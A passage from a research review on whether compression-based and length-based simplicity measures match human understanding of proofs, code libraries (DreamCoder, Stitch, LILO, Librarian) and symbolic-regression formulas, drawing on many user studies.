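Later studies in the series did include tests, but they compared formats instead of lengths. *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 people recruited online, who read proofs as trees or as text, with or without interactive controls. The statements were in English, with nonsense words such as "woal" in place of real terms so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. The tasks included finding mistakes in summaries and choosing a statement that could replace a step.

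The readers ranked trees above text, but neither the format nor the controls made a significant difference to their scores. The test was too hard to settle the matter, since any benefit of a better format would be hard to detect with an average score of 2.36 out of 12. About 60% of the readers had never worked with propositional logic. A final study with 108 people used simpler proofs and replaced the nonsense words with letters. The average was still only 2.30 out of 6, and Alrabbaa and colleagues again found no advantage for either format.

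The abstract of *In the Head of the Beholder* says that most people prefer short, tree-shaped proofs and that this made no difference to their measured understanding. The series never compared how well people understood short and long proofs, although a reader could easily infer from the abstract that it did, so the value of brevity remains open.

The ratings support shortening proofs by removing steps that readers would fill in without noticing. Programs that delete unused or trivial steps from Lean proofs do something similar. The ratings don't measure the effect of replacing a reason with an automatic tactic, because the short proofs still gave the reasons for their main steps. They also aren't evidence that the shortest proof is best. Alrabbaa and colleagues point out that a list of the definitions responsible for a conclusion amounts to a one-step proof, but can leave readers unable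 to see how the definitions combine to produce that conclusion. They propose testing such lists against full proofs.

### What mathematicians mean by a simple proof

Inglis and Aberdein (2015) found that mathematicians' ratings of a proof's beauty and simplicity were almost unrelated, which suggests that a score for simplicity would not serve as even a rough guide to beauty. They asked a large number of mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and say how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They then grouped the adjectives that tended to go together and found four dimensions on which proofs vary: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

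A short form of the survey shows where simplicity belongs. Kinnear and Inglis, in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, give its adjectives:

| Dimension | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics | ingenious, inspired, profound, striking |
| Intricacy | dense, difficult, intricate, not simple |
| Utility | applicable, informative, practical, useful |
| Precision | careful, meticulous, precise, rigorous |

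Mathematicians use "simple" as the opposite of both "intricate" and "dense", which makes length an awkward proxy. Removing lines can make a proof simpler by removing complications, but it can also make the proof denser, and so less simple, by packing the same argument into less space. The ten-step Krympa proof is probably dense in this way, since each line is a large jump that the reader has to check symbol by symbol.

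In a second study, published in 2016, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to judge the same proof, and the mathematicians disagreed widely on all four dimensions. A program that computes one number from the text can therefore agree with some of them, but not all. If the number is meant to match ratings, its designers have to decide which mathematicians' ratings to use.

Ratings also depend on things outside the proof. Kinnear and Inglis describe a third study, from 2020, in which some mathematicians learned that a proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of supposedly beautiful proofs. Pure mathematicians who knew this rated the proof's aesthetics higher. The proof's source would not affect a structural proxy, which is an advantage if we want to judge only the text.

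Students may not make the same distinctions as mathematicians. In an experiment by Sangwin and Kinnear, undergraduates compared several proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n². They gave similar answers when asked which proof was more rigorous and when asked which gave more insight, though philosophers of mathematics usually consider these qualities very different.

### Feeling of understanding and test results

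Some philosophers argue that when mathematicians call a proof beautiful, they really mean that it helps them understand. If so, a beauty rating might replace a comprehension test. Kinnear and Inglis investigated this with 146 second-year students at a British university.

The students read Georg Cantor's proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list can contain them all. Given any list, Cantor constructs a number that differs from the first entry in its first decimal place, from the second entry in its second, and so on. The new number therefore can't be on the list. Many mathematicians consider the proof a model of beauty.

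After rating the proof with the short survey, the students said how well they had understood it. They also took a 12-question comprehension test and summarised the proof in at most 40 words. Ten doctoral students compared the summaries in pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into scores. A correlation of 1 in this table would mean that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship:

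| | Correlation with aesthetic rating | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report of understanding | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Comprehension test | 0.06 | – |
| Summary | −0.02 | 0.62 |

Students who felt they understood the proof tended to rate it as slightly more beautiful, but those who did better on the test or wrote better summaries did not. We therefore learn almost nothing about whether people have understood a proof by asking them how beautiful it is. We learn more by asking how well they understood it, but the correlation between their answers and their test scores is 0.48, so many students who rate their understanding the same will have quite different scores.

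The result for intricacy is more relevant to structural proxies. Students who reported a better understanding found the proof less intricate. Once Kinnear and Inglis took these reports into account, neither the test scores nor the summaries helped predict how intricate a student would find it. So students who call a proof simple may mainly mean that they feel they have followed it. This evidence is weaker than the result for beauty, because students' answers to the four questions about intricacy were less consistent with one another.

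All these students read the same proof, so the study shows only how readers differ. If each had read several proofs, they might have understood the simpler ones better. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a confident student had misjudged their understanding or had understood something the test didn't cover.

Davies, Alcock and Jones, who developed the method of scoring summaries, write in *Comparative judgement, proof summaries and proof comprehension* (2020) that valid and reliable measures of proof comprehension remain rare. They found a correlation of only 0.28 between test scores and summary scores, while Kinnear and Inglis later found 0.62 using the same proof and a test that shared some of the same questions. In the later study, students' overall course results also correlated more strongly with their test scores (0.57) than with their summary scores (0.26). A structural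 proxy that agrees with one of these measures may therefore disagree with the other.

### Which readers, and which proofs?

The evidence looks different when we separate test scores from ratings. This table covers the experiments that changed the proof, its presentation or the reader's training:

| | Readers | Comparison | Test scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and colleagues | 300 mathematics students | Levels or linear | Better on one question, worse on another | Same reported understanding |
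| Hodds and colleagues | Mathematics students | With or without training | Better with training | – |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | 16 computer science students | Linked proofs or chatbot | Better with linked proofs | 13 preferred linked proofs |
| Borgwardt and colleagues | 16 students with some logic | Short or long | Not reported by length | Short rated easier |
| Alrabbaa and colleagues | 173 people online | Tree or text | No clear difference | Trees ranked higher |

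In every case where test scores improved, readers had an opening summary, training, or a way to try out examples, not just a different arrangement of the same steps. None of these additions would improve a proof's brevity score, and a summary would worsen it.

Most of the evidence about experts consists of ratings and eye movements. It shows that experts read differently from students and disagree with one another, but not which version of a proof they would understand better. Borgwardt and colleagues expected experience with logic to affect which format suited a reader, but found no sign that it did. However, they tested only 16 people, all students, so they could easily have missed a difference between beginners and experts.

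The proofs were also short. A reader of the cell culture proof can take in the whole argument and mainly wants to skip the trivial steps. In a proof with thousands of lines, the harder task may be finding the plan, and removing trivial steps would help with that only indirectly. Experiments on long proofs would be hard to run, though. An experimenter who wanted 290 readers for each version could find enough students for a proof about primes, but probably not enough number theorists for the compact edition of the Riemann proof.

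## Do abstractions found by compression make sense to programmers?

Programs that search for the shortest way to write a collection of code have found some functions that any programmer would recognise, such as one that applies an operation to every item in a list. They also find fragments with no obvious name, and a score based on length doesn't distinguish these from the recognisable functions. There is little evidence on whether functions found this way help readers. One small study measured which versions people preferred, and experiments on code that people had divided into functions gave mixed results.

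### When a function pays for itself

Library learning is the search for the set of functions that minimises the MDL sum, which here is the length of the library plus the length of the programs rewritten to use it. Suppose ten programs all contain this test:

```
not (today = saturday or today = sunday)
```

If ten programs each contain the same eight-token test, not counting brackets, the copies take 80 tokens. Defining the test as a function called `workday` takes nine tokens, one for the name and eight for the test. Each program then needs one token to call it, for a total of 19. The function would save tokens even with two uses (11 instead of 16), but with one use it takes 10 tokens instead of 8.

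Now suppose ten other programs each add 3 to a product. One adds a booking fee of £3 to the price of a ticket times the number of tickets. Another adds three spare chairs to the number of tables times the chairs per table. We can define

```
f(a, b) = 3 + a × b
```

and reduce 50 tokens to 38. But the only honest name for `f` is "three plus a product", which is no easier to read than the formula. The function also ties together things that have nothing to do with each other. If the booking fee rises to £4 and someone edits `f`, the number of chairs will be wrong.

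### How DreamCoder and Stitch find functions

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that writes programs to solve small tasks and builds a library as it goes. It repeats three phases:

1. **Wake.** The system searches for programs that solve the tasks, guided by a neural network. It prefers programs that are short in the current library.
2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites its solutions in many equivalent ways, looks for parts they share, and adds the parts that most reduce the total length.
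3. **Dreaming.** It makes up new tasks by running random programs built from the library, and trains the network on these and on its earlier solutions.

The abstraction phase can find patterns whose details differ, which Aryal's measure of repetition in Lean proofs would miss. In one example, the system had solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In simplified form, its solutions were:

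```
double(xs)   = if xs is empty, then []
               else first(xs) × 2, followed by double(rest(xs))
decrease(xs) = if xs is empty, then []
               else first(xs) − 1, followed by decrease(rest(xs))
```

Only the operation differs between the two solutions, so DreamCoder made the operation an argument and added the general function to its library. Programmers call this function `map`, a basic tool of functional programming. To find it, DreamCoder had to consider about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting the solutions. It stored these rewrites compactly instead of listing them one by one.

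Later functions in DreamCoder's library build on earlier ones. In list processing, it learned to filter a list, then to find the largest element, then the nth largest. With that last function, it could sort a list in five calls by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. Without the library, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues describe that version as long and cryptic. The library also made the program possible to find, since a brute-force search for the long version would take more than 10⁷² years.

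These functions are good evidence that compression can rediscover ideas people already use. But it was Ellis and colleagues themselves who judged the libraries interpretable, and they gave the list-processing system `map` and other standard functions to start with. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) are less positive in *LILO*, where they say that a reader needs expertise in both the subject and the notation to decipher a DreamCoder library.

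Stitch, a faster program for the abstraction phase, comes from Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*. It doesn't rewrite the programs first. Instead, it starts with an empty pattern and fills it in piece by piece, checking at each step where the pattern still fits. Their running example has three programs, which in ordinary notation contain these formulas:

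```
3 + (2 + 4) × 2
3 + 4 × (3 + x)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))
```

The partial pattern "3 + something" fits in four places, including the 3 + x inside the second formula. "3 + something × something" fits in three. Filling in a gap can never make a pattern fit in more places, and a function can never save more than all the text it replaces. The four places contain 24 symbols in total, so no function that begins "3 +" can save more than 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found a function that saves more than that, it can skip every pattern that begins "3 +". Skipping patterns in this way makes Stitch at least 1,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, and its libraries compress about as well.

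The best function for these three programs is `f(a, b) = 3 + a × b`, the same function that combined the booking fee with the chairs. Bowers and colleagues chose the example to explain the search, so it isn't evidence of how common such functions are in real libraries. On a set of programs that draw nuts and bolts, Stitch built up functions for recognisable shapes.

### Why the functions needed names

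Stitch gives the functions it finds labels such as `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues found that these labels were a problem when they combined Stitch with a language model. In their system, LILO, a language model writes programs, Stitch finds functions in them, and a language model then names and describes each function from examples of its use.

In a set of text-editing tasks, `fn_42` stood for "a or e or i or o or u". The language model named it `vowel_regex` and described it as matching any vowel. Functions that use it were then easier to name. For example, `fn_51` became `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

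Grand and colleagues also ran LILO without the names, and with and without a separate search that tries programs systematically. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs:

| | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
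| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO: named functions and search | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

The unnamed functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Naming the functions recovered part of the loss in two of them, but the model still did better with no library when it ran without the search. Drawing was the only kind of task where the full system clearly beat the version without a library, and its results there varied widely between runs.

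The search program, by contrast, is unaffected by names. When Grand and colleagues ran it with LILO's finished library and no language model, it solved 64% of the text-editing tasks, up from 22% with the original functions. A library that helps a search program can therefore still be poor for a reader who relies on names. The reader here was an early OpenAI coding model, and today's models may handle unnamed functions better.

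Invented functions without names can also be a problem for people. Some machine-learning programs learn logical rules from examples and invent new predicates (properties or relations) to shorten them. For instance, such a program might learn this:

```
x is a grandparent of y   if  p(x, z) and p(z, y)
p(x, y)                   if  x is the father of y
p(x, y)                   if  x is the mother of y
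```

The predicate p lets the program define grandparents with one rule instead of four, one for each combination of father and mother, and great-grandparents with one instead of eight. But the reader has to work out that p means "parent". In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested people on programs with and without invented predicates. They found that comprehension depended on how complex the program was and whether it contained predicates without meaningful names. Later experiments in the same field found that people who saw machine-learned rules that were too demanding did worse than people who had to learn without help.

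Naming a function after the fact is risky because nothing checks the name. LILO named two functions after how they loop through moves and turns, so a reader would not learn from the names that they draw polygons. It also carried over an idea from one function's description to a later function, where the idea was wrong.

### Which refactoring do programmers prefer?

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies library learning to ordinary Python. Its system, Librarian, uses a language model to rewrite a group of programs around a shared library in several ways. It discards any version that passes fewer tests than the original, then keeps the remaining version with the shortest description.

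They measure that length as the number of bits a language model needs to encode the library, plus the bits it needs for each program once it has seen the library. They did not want to count tokens because the shortest program is often unreadable, and they give golfed Perl code as an example. Familiar-looking code takes fewer bits, and the model learned what is familiar from code that people wrote, so the score is less purely structural than a token count.

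On collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian reduced the number of bits by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The average library had about ten functions, each called about five times. But 38% of the functions were used only once, even though Librarian selects for compression.

Kovačič and colleagues then checked the score against human judgement. For each of 19 problems, four judges saw two refactorings and chose the better one. The bit count agreed best with their choices, and the token count came second, with reasonable agreement.

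This is the most direct evidence that a compression score matches what programmers want from a library, but it is weak. All four judges had co-written the paper, although they didn't know which version had the better score. They were told that what mattered most was whether the functions could be reused in other programs, and that shorter main programs were not automatically better. This means they were judging design more than ease of reading, and nobody had to answer questions about the code. The pairs also included the versions with the highest and lowest scores, so the result is weaker evidence about choices between similar versions.

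In another comparison, selecting for fewer bits also reduced the token count and the cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of paths through a program. Selecting for either of the other two did not reduce the bit count as well. The bit count therefore looks like the best of the three scores if we have to choose one.

Librarian worked on small programs. When Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents to build shared libraries for whole repositories, the agents usually made the code longer. In the reported cases, description length grew by 20% to 810%. One agent sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them.

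### Libraries that go unused

Other systems let a language model decide what to put in the library, without checking that the additions shorten anything. LEGO-Prover, for example, writes proofs in Isabelle and stores lemmas intended for reuse. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover's published records and found that it had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. The model had access to 1,233 of them when it wrote a successful proof, and exactly one appeared word for word in two proofs.

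Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also found little reuse in TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, but correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes. These were reused three times in total across 3,201 questions. When the researchers prevented TroVE from using its library, it did better on three of the four subjects they tried.

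Both systems had reported better results than earlier ones, but the improvement seems to have come from making more attempts. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and compared it with a simpler method that has no library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost 6 to 14 times as much. With GPT-4o-mini and the same budget for both methods, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the problems and the simpler method solved 35.9%. With the other models, the simpler method did at least about as well as LEGO-Prover.

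These results are evidence against the claim that language models write reusable lemmas when asked to. They are weaker evidence against compression, because a score that penalized each definition would have rejected almost all of these lemmas. They also don't show that the lemmas were useless to readers, since even a lemma used only once may help a reader. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the mathematics problems were too varied for much to be reusable beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide.

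### Do people compress the past or the future?

A library learner such as DreamCoder chooses functions that shorten the programs it has already written. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same or choose functions that will shorten the programs they write later.

Sixty people built black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining simple shapes with operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save anything they made as a helper and use it in later patterns. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one. The other half had patterns in groups of four, where every pattern in a group used the same hidden shape in a different way, for example by adding a line to it or subtracting one from it.

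The grouped series is hard for a program that looks only at the past. After the first pattern in a group, the hidden shape and the finished pattern have each appeared once. The finished pattern is larger, so saving it scores better, but it is no use for the next three patterns.

Nearly everyone saved helpers, which cut the number of steps they needed by about half. Hernandez Cano and colleagues scored the helpers by how much they would shorten the solutions to the whole series, including patterns still to come. People came close to the best possible score both in the series where patterns extended earlier ones and in the grouped series. A program that compresses the past came close in the first series but fell behind in the second. Helpers written by the language model GPT-5.2 scored lower than people's in both.

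The human score is based on the helpers that people saved most often, which removes much of the noise from individual choices. A typical person's library was probably worse. Hernandez Cano and colleagues also didn't build a program that predicts future patterns, so we know people did better than the alternatives but not how.

The experiment studied people writing functions, not reading someone else's, but it suggests one way a compression score can differ from a good programmer's judgment. A programmer may write a general function because they expect to need it later, just as Mathlib's contributors state lemmas in general form. A score computed from today's code counts that function as unnecessary.

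### Does dividing code into functions help its readers?

Even a well-named function has a cost for readers, who have to leave the main program to see what it does. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people with some experience of Python to predict the output of ten short programs, each of which came in two or three versions. One program picks out the numbers in two lists that lie between given limits, then finds the numbers that the lists have in common. In one version, functions do the work. In the other, the code for picking out numbers appears twice. These are some of the results:

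| Program | Lines | Average mark out of 10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists, with functions | 24 | 4.7 | 143 s |
| Two lists, with repeated code | 19 | 5.8 | 152 s |
| Areas of rectangles, with a class | 21 | 9.4 | 73 s |
| Areas of rectangles, with coordinate pairs | 14 | 9.5 | 80 s |
| Loop that prints two messages | 3 | 8.8 | 67 s |
| Same loop, with two blank lines | 5 | 5.9 | 56 s |

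Hansen and colleagues report no significant difference between the versions of the list program with and without functions. The program uses one function twice and the other once, so the functions made it longer, and the comparison doesn't test functions that save a lot of code. The rectangle programs show that length can matter little. The 21-line version was easy, and the 14-line version took beginners longer than a plain 18-line one.

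The blank lines had a much larger effect. They come between the two messages and change neither what the program does nor its token count, but 59% of people who saw them wrongly thought the second message was outside the loop, compared with 15% of those who did not.

Alharbi and Kolovos (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Source Code Linearity on the Programmers’ Comprehension*, compared the two styles directly with 61 Java developers, most of them students. They wrote four examples of how to use a library for dates and times. Each had a linear version, which people can read from top to bottom, and a modular version, which moves some of the code into separate methods. Participants read an example until they were ready to rate their own understanding, then had to adapt it to a new problem:

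| Example | Lines, linear and modular | Median reading time, linear and modular | Correct solutions, linear and modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 and 14 | 44 s and 98 s | 88% and 62% |
| Chronology | 25 and 11 | 43 s and 109 s | 56% and 93% |
| Duration | 35 and 21 | 211 s and 137 s | 56% and 42% |
| Interval | 46 and 33 | 74 s and 169 s | 71% and 75% |

The linear versions were significantly faster to read in the first two examples, which were also the shortest. Overall, 68% of the solutions based on linear code were correct, and 69% of those based on modular code. Modular code therefore cost some readers time without making them more or less accurate. (The line counts for the modular versions probably leave out the separate methods, since moving code doesn't remove it. A score that looks only at the main program would make the same omission.)

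Both experiments used programs that fit on a screen or two. Functions may help more in a large program, where nobody can read everything and a good name lets the reader skip the details.

Programmers' ratings can also mislead. Harsch, Bye and colleagues point out in *Can We Extend the Reverse Cohesion Effect to Programming Contexts?* that research on readability metrics, including work by Scalabrino and colleagues, generally tests the metrics on existing code without systematically changing its features. They made such changes to four short Python programs and asked 129 programmers how easy each version was to understand. Helpful comments and meaningful names raised the ratings considerably. Writing the code as a few complex lines instead of many simple ones raised them only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 6.

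With all the changes combined, the average rating was 5.0 for the versions designed to be clear and 3.2 for the others. But 164 students who had to predict what the programs would print did no better with the clear versions, and did slightly worse with them after allowing for whether they had understood a program's purpose.

Half the programs in that test contained a small error, so they didn't do what they seemed meant to do. The odds of predicting the output correctly were about 4.5 times as high for programs without an error. Similarly, Hansen and colleagues found that about half their participants assumed functions called `add_1` and `twice` did what their names suggested, although the functions had no effect on the number the program printed. A wrong name from a system like LILO could mislead readers in the same way, and neither a length score nor a test of the program's output would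 reveal it.

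## Is the simplest equation the one a scientist can interpret?

The simplest equation that fits the data is often not the one a scientist can interpret. Nested functions seem to make a formula much harder to understand than extra terms do, but the most common measure of simplicity gives both the same weight. Scientists also want an equation's terms to stand for something real, and its length doesn't show whether they do.

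### How programs search for equations

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers. In symbolic regression, the computer looks for the form as well. The most common method is a genetic algorithm (Desmond, 2025, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*). It starts with random formulas, discards those that fit badly, and makes new ones by changing part of a surviving formula or swapping parts between two. The popular systems PySR and Operon work this way.

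A long enough formula can fit any data perfectly, so these programs look for formulas that are simple as well as accurate. They usually represent a formula as a tree, where each operation, variable and constant is a node, and count the nodes. The search then produces a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, made up of the most accurate formula found at each size. Here is an invented example:

| Nodes | Error of the best formula |
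|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 |

No formula here is both shorter and more accurate than another, so someone still has to choose. Some programs show the whole curve and leave the choice to the user, according to *rEGGression* (2025). PySR can automatically choose the formula with the steepest proportional fall in error per added node. In the example, it would choose the formula with seven nodes, because adding the last two nodes cuts the error to an eighth. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, object that this rule has little basis in information theory. *Comparative analysis of model selection criteria for symbolic regression* (2026) still calls choosing a single formula challenging.

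### Two formulas, five measures

The sum x + y + z is easier to interpret than sin(sin(x)). Adding 1 to any variable in the sum adds 1 to the total, whatever the others are. In sin(sin(x)), the inner sine gives a number between −1 and 1, which the outer sine takes as its angle. It is hard to think of a physical process that would do this.

Here are five ways to measure the complexity of a formula:

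- **Node count** is the number of nodes in the tree.
- **Depth** is the number of levels in the tree.
- **Visitation length** is the total of the node counts of the tree and all its subtrees, so a deeply nested node counts several times.
- **Weighted operators** is a measure from Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*. A constant scores 1 and a variable 2. A sum scores the total of its parts. A sine, exponential or logarithm scores 2 to the power of whatever is inside it.
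- **Description length**, in Bartlett and colleagues' version, is k × log₂ n bits for a formula with k nodes and n different symbols, plus the bits needed for any constants.

| | sin(sin(x)) | x + y + z |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | 3 | 5 |
| Depth | 3 | 3 |
| Visitation length | 6 | 11 |
| Weighted operators | 16 | 6 |
| Description length | 3 bits | 10 bits |

The sum is simpler only by the weighted measure, which Kommenda and colleagues designed for cases like this. In one of their examples, e^(sin √x) has four nodes and scores 65,536, while 7x² + 3x + 5 has nine nodes and scores 17. Their stated rule for square roots would make the first score even larger. However, they chose the weights themselves and didn't derive them from tests on readers.

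Constants can account for much of a formula's description length, but neither formula in the table has any. In Bartlett and colleagues' scheme, writing 3.14 to the nearest 0.01 takes about 9.3 bits, including one for the sign. Rounding it to 3.1 reduces this to about 6 bits, but the formula then fits the data less well, so its errors take more bits to encode. They choose the rounding that minimises the total. A constant therefore takes more bits when a good fit depends on its exact value.

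### Description length and the expansion of the universe

AI Feynman, a system by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, looks for symmetries and separable parts in the data and builds a formula from them. It also scores formulas by description length, but Bartlett and colleagues criticise how it handles constants. The length it assigns to a constant depends on a precision setting, not on how precisely the data determine the constant's value, and the final choice between formulas ignores how many constants they have.

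Their own program avoids the risk of missing a good formula by trying every formula up to a certain size. They tested it on the expansion of the universe, for which the standard model of cosmology gives the Friedmann equation:

**H² = A + B(1 + z)³**

H is the expansion rate, and z measures how much the universe has stretched a distant object's light on its way to us. A represents dark energy, whose density stays constant. B(1 + z)³ represents matter, which thins out as the universe expands. A cosmologist can therefore interpret each term.

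The program generated about 5.2 million formulas with up to ten nodes and ranked them by description length on two datasets: 32 measurements of the expansion rate and 1,590 supernovae. The Friedmann equation only just made the top 40 on each. The top formula on the first dataset was H² = C(1 + z)², which has a single constant. Taken literally, it describes a universe that contains only curvature, with no matter or dark energy. Bartlett and colleagues think the exponent of 2 is a compromise between 3 for matter and 0 for dark energy.

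This doesn't mean that description length failed. The data may have been too limited to justify a second constant, and Bartlett and colleagues say we should expect to recover the true equation only with enough good data. But cosmologists also have theoretical reasons to prefer the Friedmann equation, and the score takes no account of them. Accuracy alone would have been a worse guide. Even with a free exponent in place of the 3, the Friedmann equation ranked 829th and 202nd for accuracy. With x for 1 + z, the most accurate formula for the supernovae was

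**H² = (b + 1/(a − x))^(cˣ)**

Sometimes the program finds the right curve in an unfamiliar form. In a benchmark test that Desmond describes, it found this formula:

**0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²)**

The exhaustive search found the standard bell curve, which a statistician would write as e^(−x²/2)/√(2π). It did much better than the five other systems in the test, of which only Operon found a bell curve, in a longer form. But a reader has to recognise two decimals in the exhaustive search's equation as approximately 1/√(2π) and 1/√e to see what it found. Description length also depends on which operations the program may use, since tan(x) is shorter than sin(x)/cos(x) only if tan is one of them.

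### What readers find hard

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used a survey to find out which features of a formula make it hard to understand. They received 334 responses, each with answers to eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half the questions asked for a formula's output or graph, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The others asked how a formula behaves, such as whether its value stays within limits.

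For each type of formula, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence of the people answering. They then fitted an equation to predict this score, on a scale where higher is easier:

```
score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes
             − 0.5 × operations
             − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations, such as sine
             − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations directly inside another
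```

This gives 66.2 for sin(sin(x)) and 77.1 for x + y + z, so it ranks the two expressions in the same order as the weighted measure, not node count. Adding a fourth variable to the sum would lower its score by 0.9 points, whereas putting sin(sin(x)) inside a third sine would lower its score by 8.6.

The equation explains only about half the variation in the scores. The individual weights are uncertain because the features overlap, with every sine also counted as a node and an operation. A bigger limitation is that the formulas were random and their variables had no meaning. The formula e^(−kt) × cos(ωt) scores 68.0, barely better than sin(sin(x)), but any physicist would recognise it as a vibration that dies away.

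In an earlier experiment, Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 20 people each of 25 expressions for ten seconds. The participants then wrote the expression from memory and rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). These are four of the results:

| Expression | Nodes | Median rating | Correct copies out of 20 |
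|---|---|---|---|
| t + (x × z) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| e^√(log(t²)) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 0.375 | 12 |
| ((t × x)/u) − ((y − z)/x) | 11 | 0.625 | 2 |

Icke and Rosenberg predicted the ratings from four features. Size and depth made an expression harder, while dividing it into more or larger blocks made it easier. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.96, but the number of operators alone gives 0.90. With only 25 expressions, we can't be sure how much the other features add.

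The first two rows seem to conflict with Virgolin and colleagues' finding about nesting, probably because the tasks were different. A chain of functions is easy to copy from memory, even for someone who couldn't say what it does. In the third expression, for example, log(x) cancels and leaves log(y) − log(t), but people can copy the expression without noticing this. Virgolin and colleagues' questions are therefore better evidence of comprehension.

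In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) compared formulas with simpler rules. They started with a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying powers of 42 quantities. They reduced it to seven quantities with almost no loss of accuracy, then turned it into three kinds of rule. The directional rule shows only whether a high or low value of each quantity raises the risk. Of the other two, one assigns points and the other counts how many conditions hold. They did the same for a fraud detector with fewer quantities.

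Thirty-six people saw the shortened formulas and the rules. With every version, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction, but people rated all the rules as easier to understand than the formula. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference in comprehension. Professionals in finance and risk most often preferred the directional rule (57% of choices), while AI researchers preferred the points and counts (72%).

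The simpler rules were also worse at predicting defaults. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.1, the shortened formula scored 0.885, the directional rule 0.642, and the other two about 0.3. All three rules include the condition that a high income raises the risk of default. People could read this condition correctly without knowing why it would be true, which a lender would surely want to know.

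### How the measure changes the answer

A complexity measure also affects which formulas the search finds. Kommenda and colleagues ran the same genetic search with different measures, 50 times each, and compared the most accurate formula from each run. These are the averages for one set of real-world data:

| Measure minimised | Nodes | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | 94 | 0.138 |
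| Node count | 60 | 0.144 |
| Visitation length | 59 | 0.144 |
| Weighted operators | 78 | 0.138 |

The formulas are about equally accurate but differ greatly in length. However, when the true formula was a complicated mixture of sines, cosines and an exponential, the weighted measure's average error on new data was 0.82, compared with 0.02 for node count.

Virgolin and colleagues also used the score from their survey to guide a search. On 12 of 13 data sets, the formulas it found at the accurate end of the trade-off curve fitted the training data better than those from a search that minimised node count. They were often longer but typically had fewer nested functions. The researchers considered them arguably more interpretable, but didn't test them on readers. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues have since studied how to involve people in the search, in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning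 Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*.

Many researchers still report node count as a measure of interpretability. *SatelliteFormula* (2025) calls it a "key indicator of interpretability". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GESR*, report that their system's formulas for a set of physics problems average 17.2 nodes, compared with 25.6 for PySR's, and describe its output as "concise and interpretable". Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GenSR*, describe symbolic regression as a search for interpretable expressions, but their search rewards accuracy and penalizes complexity. By contrast, *SRBench++*, a project to improve the field's main benchmark, acknowledges that size is only one of many factors experts consider.

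### What scientists want besides brevity

An interpretable formula must have consistent units. Adding a length to a time is meaningless, so x + y + z makes sense only if all three variables have the same units. But consistent units don't guarantee that a formula is interpretable. For example, if x is an angle, sin(sin(x)) has consistent units, because the sine of x is a pure number and so is an angle in radians.

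Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, tested whether training on formulas with consistent units helps a neural network learn to propose formulas. When they drew a tenth of the training examples from a collection of such formulas, the network did slightly worse on known scientific formulas, perhaps because the collection lacked variety. They measured accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether people find formulas with consistent units easier to interpret.

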